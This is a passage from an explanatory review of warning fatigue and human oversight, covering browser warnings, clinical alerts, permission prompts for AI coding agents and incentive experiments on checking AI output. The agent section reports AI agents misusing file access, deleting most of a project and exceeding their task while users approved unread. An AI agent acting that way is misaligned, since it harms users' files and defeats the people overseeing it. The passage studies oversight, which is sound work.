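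Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, tested these changes on users of pre-release versions of Chrome. They measured adherence, the share of warnings after which people did not continue to the site.

| Wording | Layout and buttons | Background | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New | Grey | 58.3% |
| New | New | Yellow | 53.3% |

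The new wording alone raised adherence by about one percentage point, and the new layout raised it by another 26. The yellow background did worse than the grey one, although the team had expected it to do better. After Google released the grey version to everyone, adherence among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. Most users saw no more than one certificate warning a month, so they had little chance to get used to them, whereas the students in Vance and colleagues' app experiment saw almost five warnings a day.

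The test did not separate the effects of the blue button and the hidden link, so it can't show how much of the gain came from extra effort. In the 2014 experiment, 98% of the people who made the first click towards going ahead also made the second. That figure leaves out people who never made the first click, whom a hidden link is most likely to stop. Felt and colleagues cite earlier research in which such hurdles raised adherence by 2% to 15%, which suggests that the prominent button produced much of the gain. People may also have taken the hidden link as a sign that the browser advised against going ahead. Some may not have realised that they could go ahead, although the team saw no complaints from users who couldn't find the link.

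### Obeying a warning without understanding it

The team redesigned the warning mainly to help people understand it, and largely failed. They tested the wording in short surveys with 7,537 responses. In one question, they asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking their email. The correct answer was that a hacker might read the email, and the wrong one was that the computer might get malicious software. The share who answered correctly rose from 37.7% with the old wording to 49.2% with the new, which is about what guessing would achieve. When the team asked what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website, only 18% chose bank statements. Most thought that everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

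People therefore obeyed the new warning much more often without understanding it much better. They can leave a site without checking whether the warning is right, just as they can click "continue" without checking. Felt and colleagues did not know which warnings came from real attacks, so they could not say whether people had become better at telling attacks from false alarms.

This limits how far the result applies to other kinds of review. A browser can steer people towards leaving a site because leaving is nearly always safe, but a programmer who rejects every change an AI system proposes gets no work done. A prominent default can move people towards the option the software recommends, but a reviewer is most needed when that recommendation is wrong.

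### When people notice a warning and disbelieve it

People can also respond very differently to the same warning. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) examined nearly four million of Chrome's malware warnings. People ignored 13.1% of the warnings about sites they hadn't visited before and 25.4% of the warnings about sites they had. Prominence can't explain this difference, because the warning filled the page in both cases.

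A more likely explanation is that people did not believe the warning. In an accompanying survey, they said it was probably a mistake because a well-known website was unlikely to contain malicious software. They did not seem to realise that attackers can compromise a reputable site. This is another case of people misjudging the fault rate.

An incident in February 2013 suggests that people take warnings about familiar sites more seriously when another source confirms them. Attackers had compromised an advertising network, which led Chrome to display warnings on popular sites, including YouTube and ABC News. News outlets reported the warnings and told people to heed them. The rate at which Chrome users clicked through warnings fell from 15% to 8% that day, then returned to 15% once the warnings disappeared from those sites. This was a single incident, so the drop may have had other causes.

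Akhawe and Felt's data fit both fading attention and disbelief. Chrome users clicked through the most common certificate warning, for a certificate from an unrecognised issuer, 81.8% of the time, but clicked through warnings about expired certificates only 57.4% of the time. They also dismissed the most common warning fastest, with about half of the clicks through it coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as fatigue. They also suggest that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site used to work, whereas a site with an unrecognised issuer produces the same warning on every visit.

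Firefox's main warning didn't name the error, which appeared only in a later dialog. People who reached that dialog went ahead between about 78% and 88% of the time, whatever the error was. In Chrome, where the main text described the error, behaviour varied much more from one error to another. At least some Chrome users were apparently reading the text and responding to it, even though many decided within a couple of seconds.

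### Permission prompts for AI agents

Coding agents have revived the problem of repeated warnings. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run hundreds of commands on a user's computer during a task. Depending on the settings, they stop before some commands to ask the user for permission. These prompts are hard to miss because they block the agent's work. But if a session produces 200 prompts and the user spends 30 seconds checking each one, checking takes 100 minutes, which removes much of the benefit of using an agent.

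Many users respond by turning the prompts off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Automatic approval, nicknamed "YOLO mode", lets an agent act without asking and contributed to 80 of the reports. Prompts that told the user too little contributed to 31.

These counts show how review fails, but not how often. Each report could have several causes, and the AI model's own mistakes contributed to 168 of the 290. Another limitation is that 83 reports described a weakness without demonstrating any harm. People are also more likely to post about a deleted project than about a session where they turned the prompts off and nothing went wrong. The data therefore can't show how much safer users would have been if they had left the prompts on and kept clicking "yes".

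The uninformative prompts show why noticing isn't enough. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. To find out what the command will do, the user has to open the file, because rereading the prompt won't tell them. Zhong and colleagues also show a Codex prompt in which a long command changes one word in one file. With a single click, the user can approve it and choose not to be asked again about "sed -i", a command for editing files. That takes less effort than reading every such prompt carefully.

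Changing the appearance of these prompts, as Vance and colleagues did with app permissions, might slow habituation. But the students in that experiment could find the fault by reading a short list in plain English, while an agent's user often has only a command whose effects depend on other files. Zhong and colleagues let the user review results instead of commands. Their experimental file system holds back an agent's changes and shows which files would be different, so that the user can accept or reject the changes at the end.

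Restrictions that obstruct work too often can also leave people with less protection than before. Some agents run commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files a command can reach. When a legitimate command fails there, the software may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests push users to disable the sandbox. In another case, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

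For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Participants said they decided whether to approve an action based on what it could affect, how risky it was and whether it fitted the task, rather than approving everything blindly. They were more comfortable with limited, low-risk access than with destructive actions or access to sensitive data. How closely they looked also depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was, how little time they had and what might happen if something went wrong. Most of these factors concern time pressure and the possible consequences of an action, which a more prominent prompt would not change.

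People may not behave the way they believe they do. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which some code was labelled as written by an AI system. Developers looked at the labelled code for longer but did not review it more thoroughly overall, although they had said they would.

Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some of the agent's actions went beyond what it was supposed to do. One group approved actions individually, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The written rules blocked fewer of the excessive actions than either alternative. But people had explicitly approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked for permission.

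Some researchers are building systems that use a person's past decisions to predict what they will allow in future. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. A system that made this mistake would stop asking users about actions they had been approving without checking.

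## Why clinicians override most alerts

When a prescribing system shows an alert, a doctor can look into it or click past it, much like the user of a coding agent responding to a prompt. Doctors usually click past it. Many alerts are wrong or irrelevant, and doctors are right to dismiss those. The term hospitals use for this behavior, "alert fatigue", leaves out these correct dismissals, because it suggests that doctors have grown too tired of alerts to take them in.

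### How an alert appears and disappears

When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against a set of rules and the patient's record. A rule may list two drugs that interact badly, a maximum dose, or a level of kidney function below which a drug becomes dangerous. If the order matches a rule, an alert appears. The rules often leave out facts that would make an alert pointless. *On the alert* (Coleman, van der Sijs and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a warning that two drugs together may sedate a patient too heavily, which is of little use if the patient is under anaesthetic.

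Most of the alerts that researchers study are interruptive, meaning the doctor has to respond before carrying on. They are usually pop-ups with one button to cancel the order and another to keep it. Some also ask for a reason, and doctors often answer that they will monitor the patient or that the patient has tolerated the drug before. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) cites a study that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of cases where the prescriber had promised it.

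The override rate also depends on how researchers count. About half of the studies that Hussain and colleagues reviewed counted clicks inside the pop-up. The others searched the patient's record for later changes, because a doctor may dismiss a warning and then lower the dose a minute later. Three studies did both. In those studies, doctors accepted 18%, 26% and 40% of alerts when only clicks were counted, and 47%, 41% and 66% when later changes were included. The higher figures may be too high, since some doctors would have made the change without an alert, but the lower ones miss some of the alerts that doctors acted on.

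### How many overrides are right

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimated an average override rate of 79.8% for drug interaction alerts.

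Researchers judge whether overrides were appropriate by asking pharmacists or doctors to review patients' charts and compare each decision with published guidelines. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, between 29.4% and 100% of overrides were appropriate. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the inappropriate share ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts. Ten of them covered override rates, but only three covered whether the overrides were appropriate.

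Two studies in Poly and colleagues' review show that an override rate can be misleading on its own. In intensive care, Wong and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 91.9% of drug interaction alerts, and that 82% of those overrides were appropriate. In outpatient clinics, Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 60.2% of alerts, but that only 12% of those overrides were appropriate. For every 100 alerts, the intensive care staff wrongly overrode about 17 and the clinic staff about 53. The comparison is rough because each research team used its own criteria for an appropriate override.

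Inappropriate overrides seem to put patients at greater risk. In Wong and colleagues' intensive care study, every 100 inappropriate overrides led to 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries, compared with 2.7 for every 100 appropriate ones.

An override that chart reviewers rate as appropriate does not show that the doctor checked anything. Reviewers judge the decision, and a doctor who dismisses every alert unread will make many correct decisions if most alerts are useless.

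Alerts can change what clinicians do even when most are overridden. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* tested alerts that suggested adding a missing diagnosis, such as asthma, to a patient's list of medical problems. Clinicians added the diagnosis in 22.1% of cases when they saw the alert, compared with 2.3% in the control group, where the software logged the alert without displaying it. Seeing the alert made clinicians almost ten times as likely to add the diagnosis, even though by the usual measure they ignored 78% of the alerts.

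The evidence on prescribing alerts is more mixed. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them. But most of the studies were of poor quality, and only 8 of the 13 randomised trials showed an improvement. Drug interaction alerts helped in only 5 of the 10 studies where their effect could be judged separately. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of eight stricter studies, covering 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts roughly doubled the odds that clinicians would change their prescribing, but did not clearly reduce the harmful interactions they were supposed to prevent.

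### Why a good rule produces mostly false alarms

When dangerous prescriptions are rare, a rule can catch nearly all of them even though almost all of its alerts are false alarms. The following invented numbers illustrate this.

Suppose doctors write 10,000 prescriptions, of which 50 are dangerous. An alert rule flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
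|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 45 | 995 | 1,040 |
| No alert | 5 | 8,955 | 8,960 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 1,040 alerts point to a real danger, so their predictive value is 4.3%. In general,

predictive value = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

where p is the share of prescriptions that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous prescriptions that the rule catches, and f is the share of safe ones that it flags by mistake. Because safe prescriptions outnumber dangerous ones by 199 to 1, even a small f produces a flood of false alarms.

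If the rule caught all 50 dangerous prescriptions, its predictive value would rise only to 4.8%. Cutting false alarms from 10% of safe prescriptions to 1% would raise it to 31%. Using the same rule on a ward where dangerous prescriptions are ten times as common would raise it by about as much, which is one reason to tailor alerts to the setting where doctors will see them.

Real figures can be about as low as the invented one. Pharmaceutical Press describes a study of an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) over ten months were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90% of the alerts, and the researchers judged most of the overrides to be right.

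In the invented example, a doctor who dismisses every alert makes the right decision 96% of the time. If checking an alert takes one minute, a doctor who checks them all spends about 23 minutes for each dangerous prescription found. Many dangerous prescriptions do no harm. If one in 20 would have injured the patient, preventing one injury takes nearly eight hours of checking.

Whether ignoring the alerts makes sense therefore depends on how serious the injury is. Eight hours is too long to spend preventing a mild rash but very little to spend preventing a death. But the doctor loses the time and the patient suffers the injury, so ignoring the alerts can suit the doctor either way. It also lets through all 45 dangerous prescriptions that the rule caught.

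### Fading attention or learned irrelevance

Alert fatigue could have two causes. One is habituation, which weakens doctors' response to accurate and useless alerts alike. The other is learned irrelevance, in which doctors notice an alert, recognise its type, and dismiss it because that type has rarely been useful. A new design should restore the response if the cause is habituation, but it should have little lasting effect if doctors have learned that the alerts are irrelevant. In that case, the hospital needs better alerts.

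Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested similar ideas on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

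Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per appointment, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share that were repeats. A repeat was the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. The amount of work made no detectable difference, as clinicians with more appointments accepted reminders about as often as those with fewer.

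Ancker and colleagues looked for habituation by following six newly introduced reminders. If clinicians were getting used to them, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only the flu vaccination reminder followed that pattern, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. The researchers concluded that uninformative alerts and complex work explained the overrides better than desensitisation did.

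This evidence favours learned irrelevance, but not decisively. A repeated reminder is both less informative and more familiar, so the effect of repeats fits either explanation. There were also only six new reminders, and the clinicians were already receiving thousands of alerts a year, so they may have stopped paying attention to all such alerts before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues cite one experiment that did find a decline, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

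The study's most surprising result was that nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts more than four times as often as physicians using the same software, although both rates were below 1%. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may rely on the advice more because they have had less training in pharmacology. If so, physicians already know some of what nurse practitioners learn from the alerts.

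A more specific alert gives stronger evidence that clinicians respond to what an alert says. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on an alert for patients whose genes make them break down certain painkillers slowly. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of these alerts in every year from 2020 to 2024. The rate may have held steady because there were only 2,361 alerts in that time, too few for anyone to get used to them. But clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts about patients who had taken such painkillers before, and only about 4% of the others. Fading attention can't easily explain such a large gap. Similarly, Chrome users were more likely to ignore malware warnings about sites they had already visited.

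Learned irrelevance does not explain everything either. If clinicians learned which alerts were accurate, they would mostly follow the accurate ones. In Nanji and colleagues' outpatient study, clinicians overrode 78% of alerts about kidney function, and only 12% of those overrides were appropriate. By the chart reviewers' standards, at least two-thirds of the kidney alerts deserved a response. The same clinicians overrode just 29% of alerts about duplicate drugs, and 82% of those overrides were appropriate. They clearly treated the two kinds of alert differently, but not according to which kind was right. They may have learned that ignoring a kidney alert rarely led to visible harm, which does not mean the alert was wrong.

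Ray and colleagues argue that the differences in override rates in the same study suggest clinicians underestimated particular risks, because general fatigue should produce similar rates for every kind of alert. If so, they conclude, explaining more clearly how serious an interaction is might help more than reducing the number of alerts.

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia, who described both processes. Some failed to notice alerts, mostly those that didn't interrupt them. Many recognised an alert from its title or colour and cancelled it without reading further. One had read a particular alert the first time and afterwards remembered only that "this is not relevant to me". Some became more careful after making a mistake, but one of them described growing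 complacent again when nothing else went wrong.

Clinicians who learn that alerts are usually irrelevant can also start overriding them out of habit, regardless of their content. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians miss accurate alerts too. Their initial judgement about the alerts was reasonable, but they stopped updating it.

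Researchers have had trouble settling the matter partly because few of them define alert fatigue in a measurable way. Of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, only one did, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. The claim that too many alerts cause fatigue then can't be tested, because it is true by definition. Researchers more often infer fatigue from high override rates, but then they can't also use fatigue to explain the overrides.

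Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. This would exclude doctors who correctly dismiss useless alerts and doctors who never believed the alerts. It would not by itself separate habituation from learned distrust, since either could cause the fall, so researchers would need to measure those separately. Ray and colleagues say their proposal still needs testing.

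### When hospitals cut, tier or reroute alerts

The simplest remedy is to switch off the least useful alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it did this. The rate could have fallen this much without pharmacists paying more attention to the remaining alerts. Suppose they override 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that they always override. They now override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%.

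A better test is whether clinicians prescribe fewer dangerous combinations. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan for a trial in which intensive care units would switch to a tailored set of alerts one after another, in random order. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports the result for 9,887 patients. When the software warned only about highly relevant interactions, patients received 12–14% fewer high-risk combinations, and staff more often monitored the remaining ones properly. That improvement can't be just an arithmetic effect of removing useless alerts. But the trial doesn't show which explanation is right, because under either one, alerts should work better when they appear less often and are more often right.

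Other hospitals keep the minor alerts but sort them into tiers by risk. At a hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped about 1%. These figures are weak evidence about attention, because the tiers covered different kinds of problem and a mandatory alert works mainly by limiting what the doctor can do. Hussain and colleagues compared studies of alerts that do not block an order. In those studies, none of tiering, asking for a reason, or adding a shortcut for correcting the order appeared to raise acceptance.

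Sending alerts to pharmacists, who then decided which ones to raise with the doctor, was the only change that seemed to help. Among 22 studies that measured acceptance from patients' records, doctors accepted 38.7% of the advice in pop-ups and 61.6% of the advice delivered in other ways. Only seven studies covered the alternatives to pop-ups, and four of those studies used pharmacists. The hospitals also differed in many other respects.

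Hussain and colleagues think doctors may have found the pharmacists' advice more acceptable because the pharmacists had filtered out irrelevant alerts, which would be a gain in predictive value. But they also suggest that a pharmacist's advice is more polite than a pop-up in red capitals, and that doctors may think more clearly when someone else handles the details.

Filtering is probably only part of the explanation. In *Development and implementation of “Check of Medication Appropriateness” (CMA)*, pharmacists reviewed the software's alerts and advised doctors on four kinds of problem. Doctors accepted 56% of the advice when the pharmacist left an electronic note and 83% when the pharmacist also telephoned. Pharmacists had screened the advice in both cases, so the difference is not obviously due to greater accuracy. A phone call is harder to overlook than a note, but it also lets the pharmacist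 explain the problem and means the doctor has to answer a colleague. The pharmacists may also have telephoned about the more serious cases.

Better design can help without a pharmacist. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* compared a commercial alert recommending a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, with its researchers' redesigned version. Clinicians immediately dismissed 38% of the redesigned alerts, against 72% of the commercial ones. They prescribed the drug after 14% of the redesigned alerts and none of the commercial ones, so most of the redesigned alerts that they didn't immediately dismiss still didn't lead to a prescription. The numbers were small, with 106 redesigned alerts and 59 commercial ones.

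A hospital would have to change one thing at a time to learn whether doctors accept alerts more often because they notice them or because the alerts are more often right. It could give some doctors the same alerts in a new format and others more accurate alerts in the old format, then count dangerous prescriptions in each group. It would also need to record how many other alerts the doctors were seeing, which researchers seldom do. *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 106 randomised trials of software that advises clinicians, and only six mentioned whether the site was using any other such tools.

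## What money and higher stakes change

A bonus or penalty changes what a mistake costs the reviewer but leaves the alert the same, so it can help show whether costs and consequences determine who checks. Several experiments have tried this, with conflicting results. In one, a few cents changed how people responded to warnings. In another, a bonus worth more than a month's income barely improved participants' answers.

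### Losing a bonus with one click

People who ignore a warning in an experiment usually lose nothing. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) set out to change that in *Replication*. They first repeated Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' test of repeated dialog boxes and again found that swiping across the text helped people notice when it changed. After 20 repetitions, 37% of those who had to swipe followed the new instruction, compared with 15% of those who saw a plain dialog.

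A later version of the experiment added bonuses. In it, 1,236 online workers decided whether to open a series of messages. Each dialog named the signer as either "University of Bonn" or "Unknown", and workers were instructed to accept the first kind as good and refuse the second as bad. They saw one, three or 20 good messages before the first bad one, followed by a longer mixture of both. One group earned 2.5 cents for each good message they accepted and another earned 10 cents, up to 50 cents in total per worker. Workers in both groups lost everything they had earned if they accepted a bad message. A third group had no bonus.

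The 2.5-cent bonus lowered the rate of wrong acceptances by 12 percentage points, and the 10-cent bonus lowered it by 14. The error ranges (7 to 18 points and 9 to 20 points) overlap almost completely, although Busse and colleagues concluded that more money worked better. Both bonuses stopped at a total of 50 cents, so the larger one mainly let people reach the limit sooner. Repetition had a slightly larger effect than either bonus. Among people with plain dialogs, seeing 20 good messages first instead of one raised wrong acceptances by 16 points.

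The money did less to prevent a first mistake. Most people who lost their bonus lost it at the first bad message. Among workers who had seen one or three good messages beforehand, the typical worker on the 2.5-cent bonus made a mistake sooner than the typical worker with no bonus. The bonus clearly helped only after 20 good messages. Most workers with a bonus then never made a mistake, while the typical worker without one accepted the first bad message.

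Workers who had more money to lose when they made their first mistake made slightly fewer mistakes afterwards. The correlation was only 0.13, and it doesn't show that the loss taught them anything, because careful workers would tend to earn more before their first mistake and also make fewer mistakes later.

In this experiment, the check was reading one name, which anyone could do in a second. The dialogs were the workers' whole job, so checking didn't interrupt anything else. Workers with a bonus could also see their running total on the screen, which constantly reminded them of the money.

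### A prize that made no difference

A bonus had no such effect in an experiment closer to the review of AI output. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted from it, and the worker had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and made some of them faulty. They scored the answers for the last seven tables, four of which had a faulty figure.

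Just before starting, half of the workers learned that the most accurate 10% would receive £0.75 on top of their basic £1.95. The prize had no significant effect on accuracy, the number of figures workers rejected, the faults they missed or the correct figures they wrongly rejected.

Beck and colleagues suggest that the prize may have been too small or seemed out of reach. It averaged 7.5 pence per worker, or less than a penny per table. Workers also couldn't tell whether spending another minute on a table would put them in the top tenth.

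Another possibility is that workers were already doing their best. They caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of figures that broke a rule for what counts as valid, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. One table's figure was correct, but workers could recognise this only if they knew about two methods of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% of workers judged it correctly. Workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether their answer was right or wrong.

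But ability can't be the whole explanation. About one in five of the simpler faults also went unnoticed, even though a careful comparison with the table would have exposed them. A better-designed bonus might have improved the results.

The experiment also varied how much effort it took to disagree. Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to supply a value caught fewer wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. The two effects roughly cancelled out, leaving accuracy at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it. That difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics.

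A little extra typing changed behaviour when a cash prize did not. Workers could agree with one click, but to disagree they had to find the right number, and some apparently agreed to avoid the search. Others may have looked for the right number, found that it matched the AI's, and withdrawn their objection. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the figures and another correct the ones the first group rejects, so that the extra work doesn't discourage people.

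Workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than the prize did. Among workers surveyed a week earlier, those with a less favourable view of AI missed fewer faults and were more accurate overall. These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the workers may explain the result. But it fits the idea that people check more when they expect the machine to be wrong.

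### Paying people to disagree with the AI

Holstein and colleagues tested their proposed bonus for independent answers on 180 people. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence. They could accept the AI's answer with one click, or press "solve" and pick a category from a grid.

The researchers divided people into three groups of 60 and gave each group a different pay scheme with the same maximum payout of £1.80. The last column covers photographs that the AI got wrong but most people could identify.

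| Pay scheme | Pay for a correct answer from the AI | Pay for a correct answer after pressing "solve" | Photographs on which people followed the AI | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where people outperform the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 6p | 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Flat bonus | 3p | 6p | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 9p if the AI's confidence was below 50%, otherwise 3p | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

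The flat bonus cut reliance on the AI by about three-quarters without making people more accurate. Pressing "solve" and then choosing the AI's answer from the grid paid twice as much as following the AI openly, however accurate the AI was, so people had almost no reason to follow it openly. If the AI was right about 60% of the photographs, for example, following it openly earned 1.8p on average, while pressing "solve" and choosing the same answer earned 3.6p.

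Many people seem to have worked this out. The rate of pressing "solve" and then giving the AI's answer was 17.3% with no bonus, 31.8% with the targeted bonus and 45.4% with the flat one. Some of these matches must have been honest agreement, since a person and an AI can both recognise a dog. But several participants described doing it for the money. One said they would claim the bonus "if I was pretty sure and the AI backed it up".

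People with the flat bonus also got through the most photographs, averaging 26.9, compared with 25.4 for people with no bonus and 23.6 for those with the targeted bonus. Solving should take longer than following the AI, so their speed suggests that they put little work into much of the extra solving. An organisation that measured only how often people followed the AI would have judged the flat bonus the most successful scheme.

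The targeted bonus was harder to exploit because it applied only when the AI was unsure of its answer. In those cases, copying the AI would usually produce a wrong answer and earn nothing. When the AI was confident, there was no bonus to exploit. The scheme depends on the AI's confidence matching its accuracy, and it gives people no extra reason to look for the AI's confident mistakes. People also found the scheme more mentally demanding.

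The fall in reliance is far too large to be due to chance, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%, about a quarter of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, that difference would normally give a t statistic of about 1.4, which is not statistically significant. Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to participants whose scores they could measure more precisely and report a t statistic of 9.7, which seems too high for a sample this small. Across all the photographs that carried the targeted bonus, accuracy rose by only 1.3 points.

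Reliance on the AI was also only part of the problem. Even with no bonus, people followed the AI on 22% of the photographs where people outperform it but got half of those photographs wrong, so openly following the AI can explain fewer than half of the mistakes. In most of the other mistakes, people chose to solve the problem and still failed to identify the picture.

### When the AI is wrong and people believe it

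Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to question an AI's answer, but only if they suspect it might be wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and participants could always decline to answer. Some also had access to advice from an AI system, which the researchers chose because it got nearly all of these questions wrong.

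In three of the experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions that people declined and the share they answered correctly, without and with money at stake.

| Experiment | AI advice | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule explained once | None | 17% → 21% | 28% → 33% |
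| Payment rule explained once | On request | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% |
| Reminder at every question | None | 32% → 41% | 28% → 27% |
| Reminder at every question | On request | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| Reminder at every question | Always shown | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |

The last experiment also had groups that received no advice. Money raised the share of questions they declined from 35% to 39%, which was not a significant change, and their accuracy stayed at 27%.

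When advice was available, money made people somewhat more careful. In the experiment with reminders and advice on request, they consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3, and their accuracy rose by five points. They still did much worse than people who had no AI to ask. At these rates, someone with AI advice would lose an average of six cents per question under the payment rule, compared with half a cent for someone without it.

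People may have kept answering because they believed the advice. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with money at stake and access to AI rated theirs at an average of 74 out of 100, compared with 38 for people without AI. With that much confidence, it made sense to answer. The payment gave them a stronger reason to be right but no evidence that the advice was wrong. They were much like a reviewer who bears the full consequences of any faults that get through but underestimates how often the machine makes them.

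These experiments also offer some evidence that salience matters. When Marcoccia and colleagues explained the payment rule only once, it had no detectable effect on how often people declined to answer. When they repeated it at every question, people declined more often, both with and without AI advice. The reminders may not be the only cause, because the researchers had also stopped asking people how confident they were, a question that might have encouraged guessing. If the reminders were the only cause, drawing attention to the same payments made them more effective.

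Feedback can provide what the payments did not. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Anyone who can add can check a proposed answer. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but then the bat would cost 110 and the total would be 120. The correct answer is 5 shillings.

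In one experiment, 450 people could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to give wrong answers to some puzzles. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The control group received neither the rewards nor the feedback.

Among people who consulted the assistant, those with money and feedback rejected its wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its correct advice slightly more often (92.2% vs. 87.6%). They were therefore better at telling good advice from bad. General distrust of the AI would have made them reject more of both. On puzzles where the assistant was set to be wrong, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5%.

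Even so, people with money and feedback followed wrong advice more than half the time when they consulted the assistant. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the money, because Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together. Feedback alone would have taught people that the assistant made mistakes. The film experiments, which offered money without feedback, produced gains of only five to seven points when people had AI advice. But the comparison is loose, because people can check a puzzle by thinking about it, which doesn't work for a film they barely remember.

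### More effort, the same mistakes

Raising the stakes can also make people work harder without making them more accurate. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease from computer-generated X-rays of imaginary creatures. A creature was ill if it had at least two of the listed symptoms. Participants diagnosed 40 X-rays alone, then diagnosed them again with advice from an AI system that was right about 28 of them.

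For the low-stakes group, the disease was mild, and participants had a £1.50 bonus that would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. For the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening and the treatment invasive. Their bonus was £4.50, and it would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90% and disappear at 75%.

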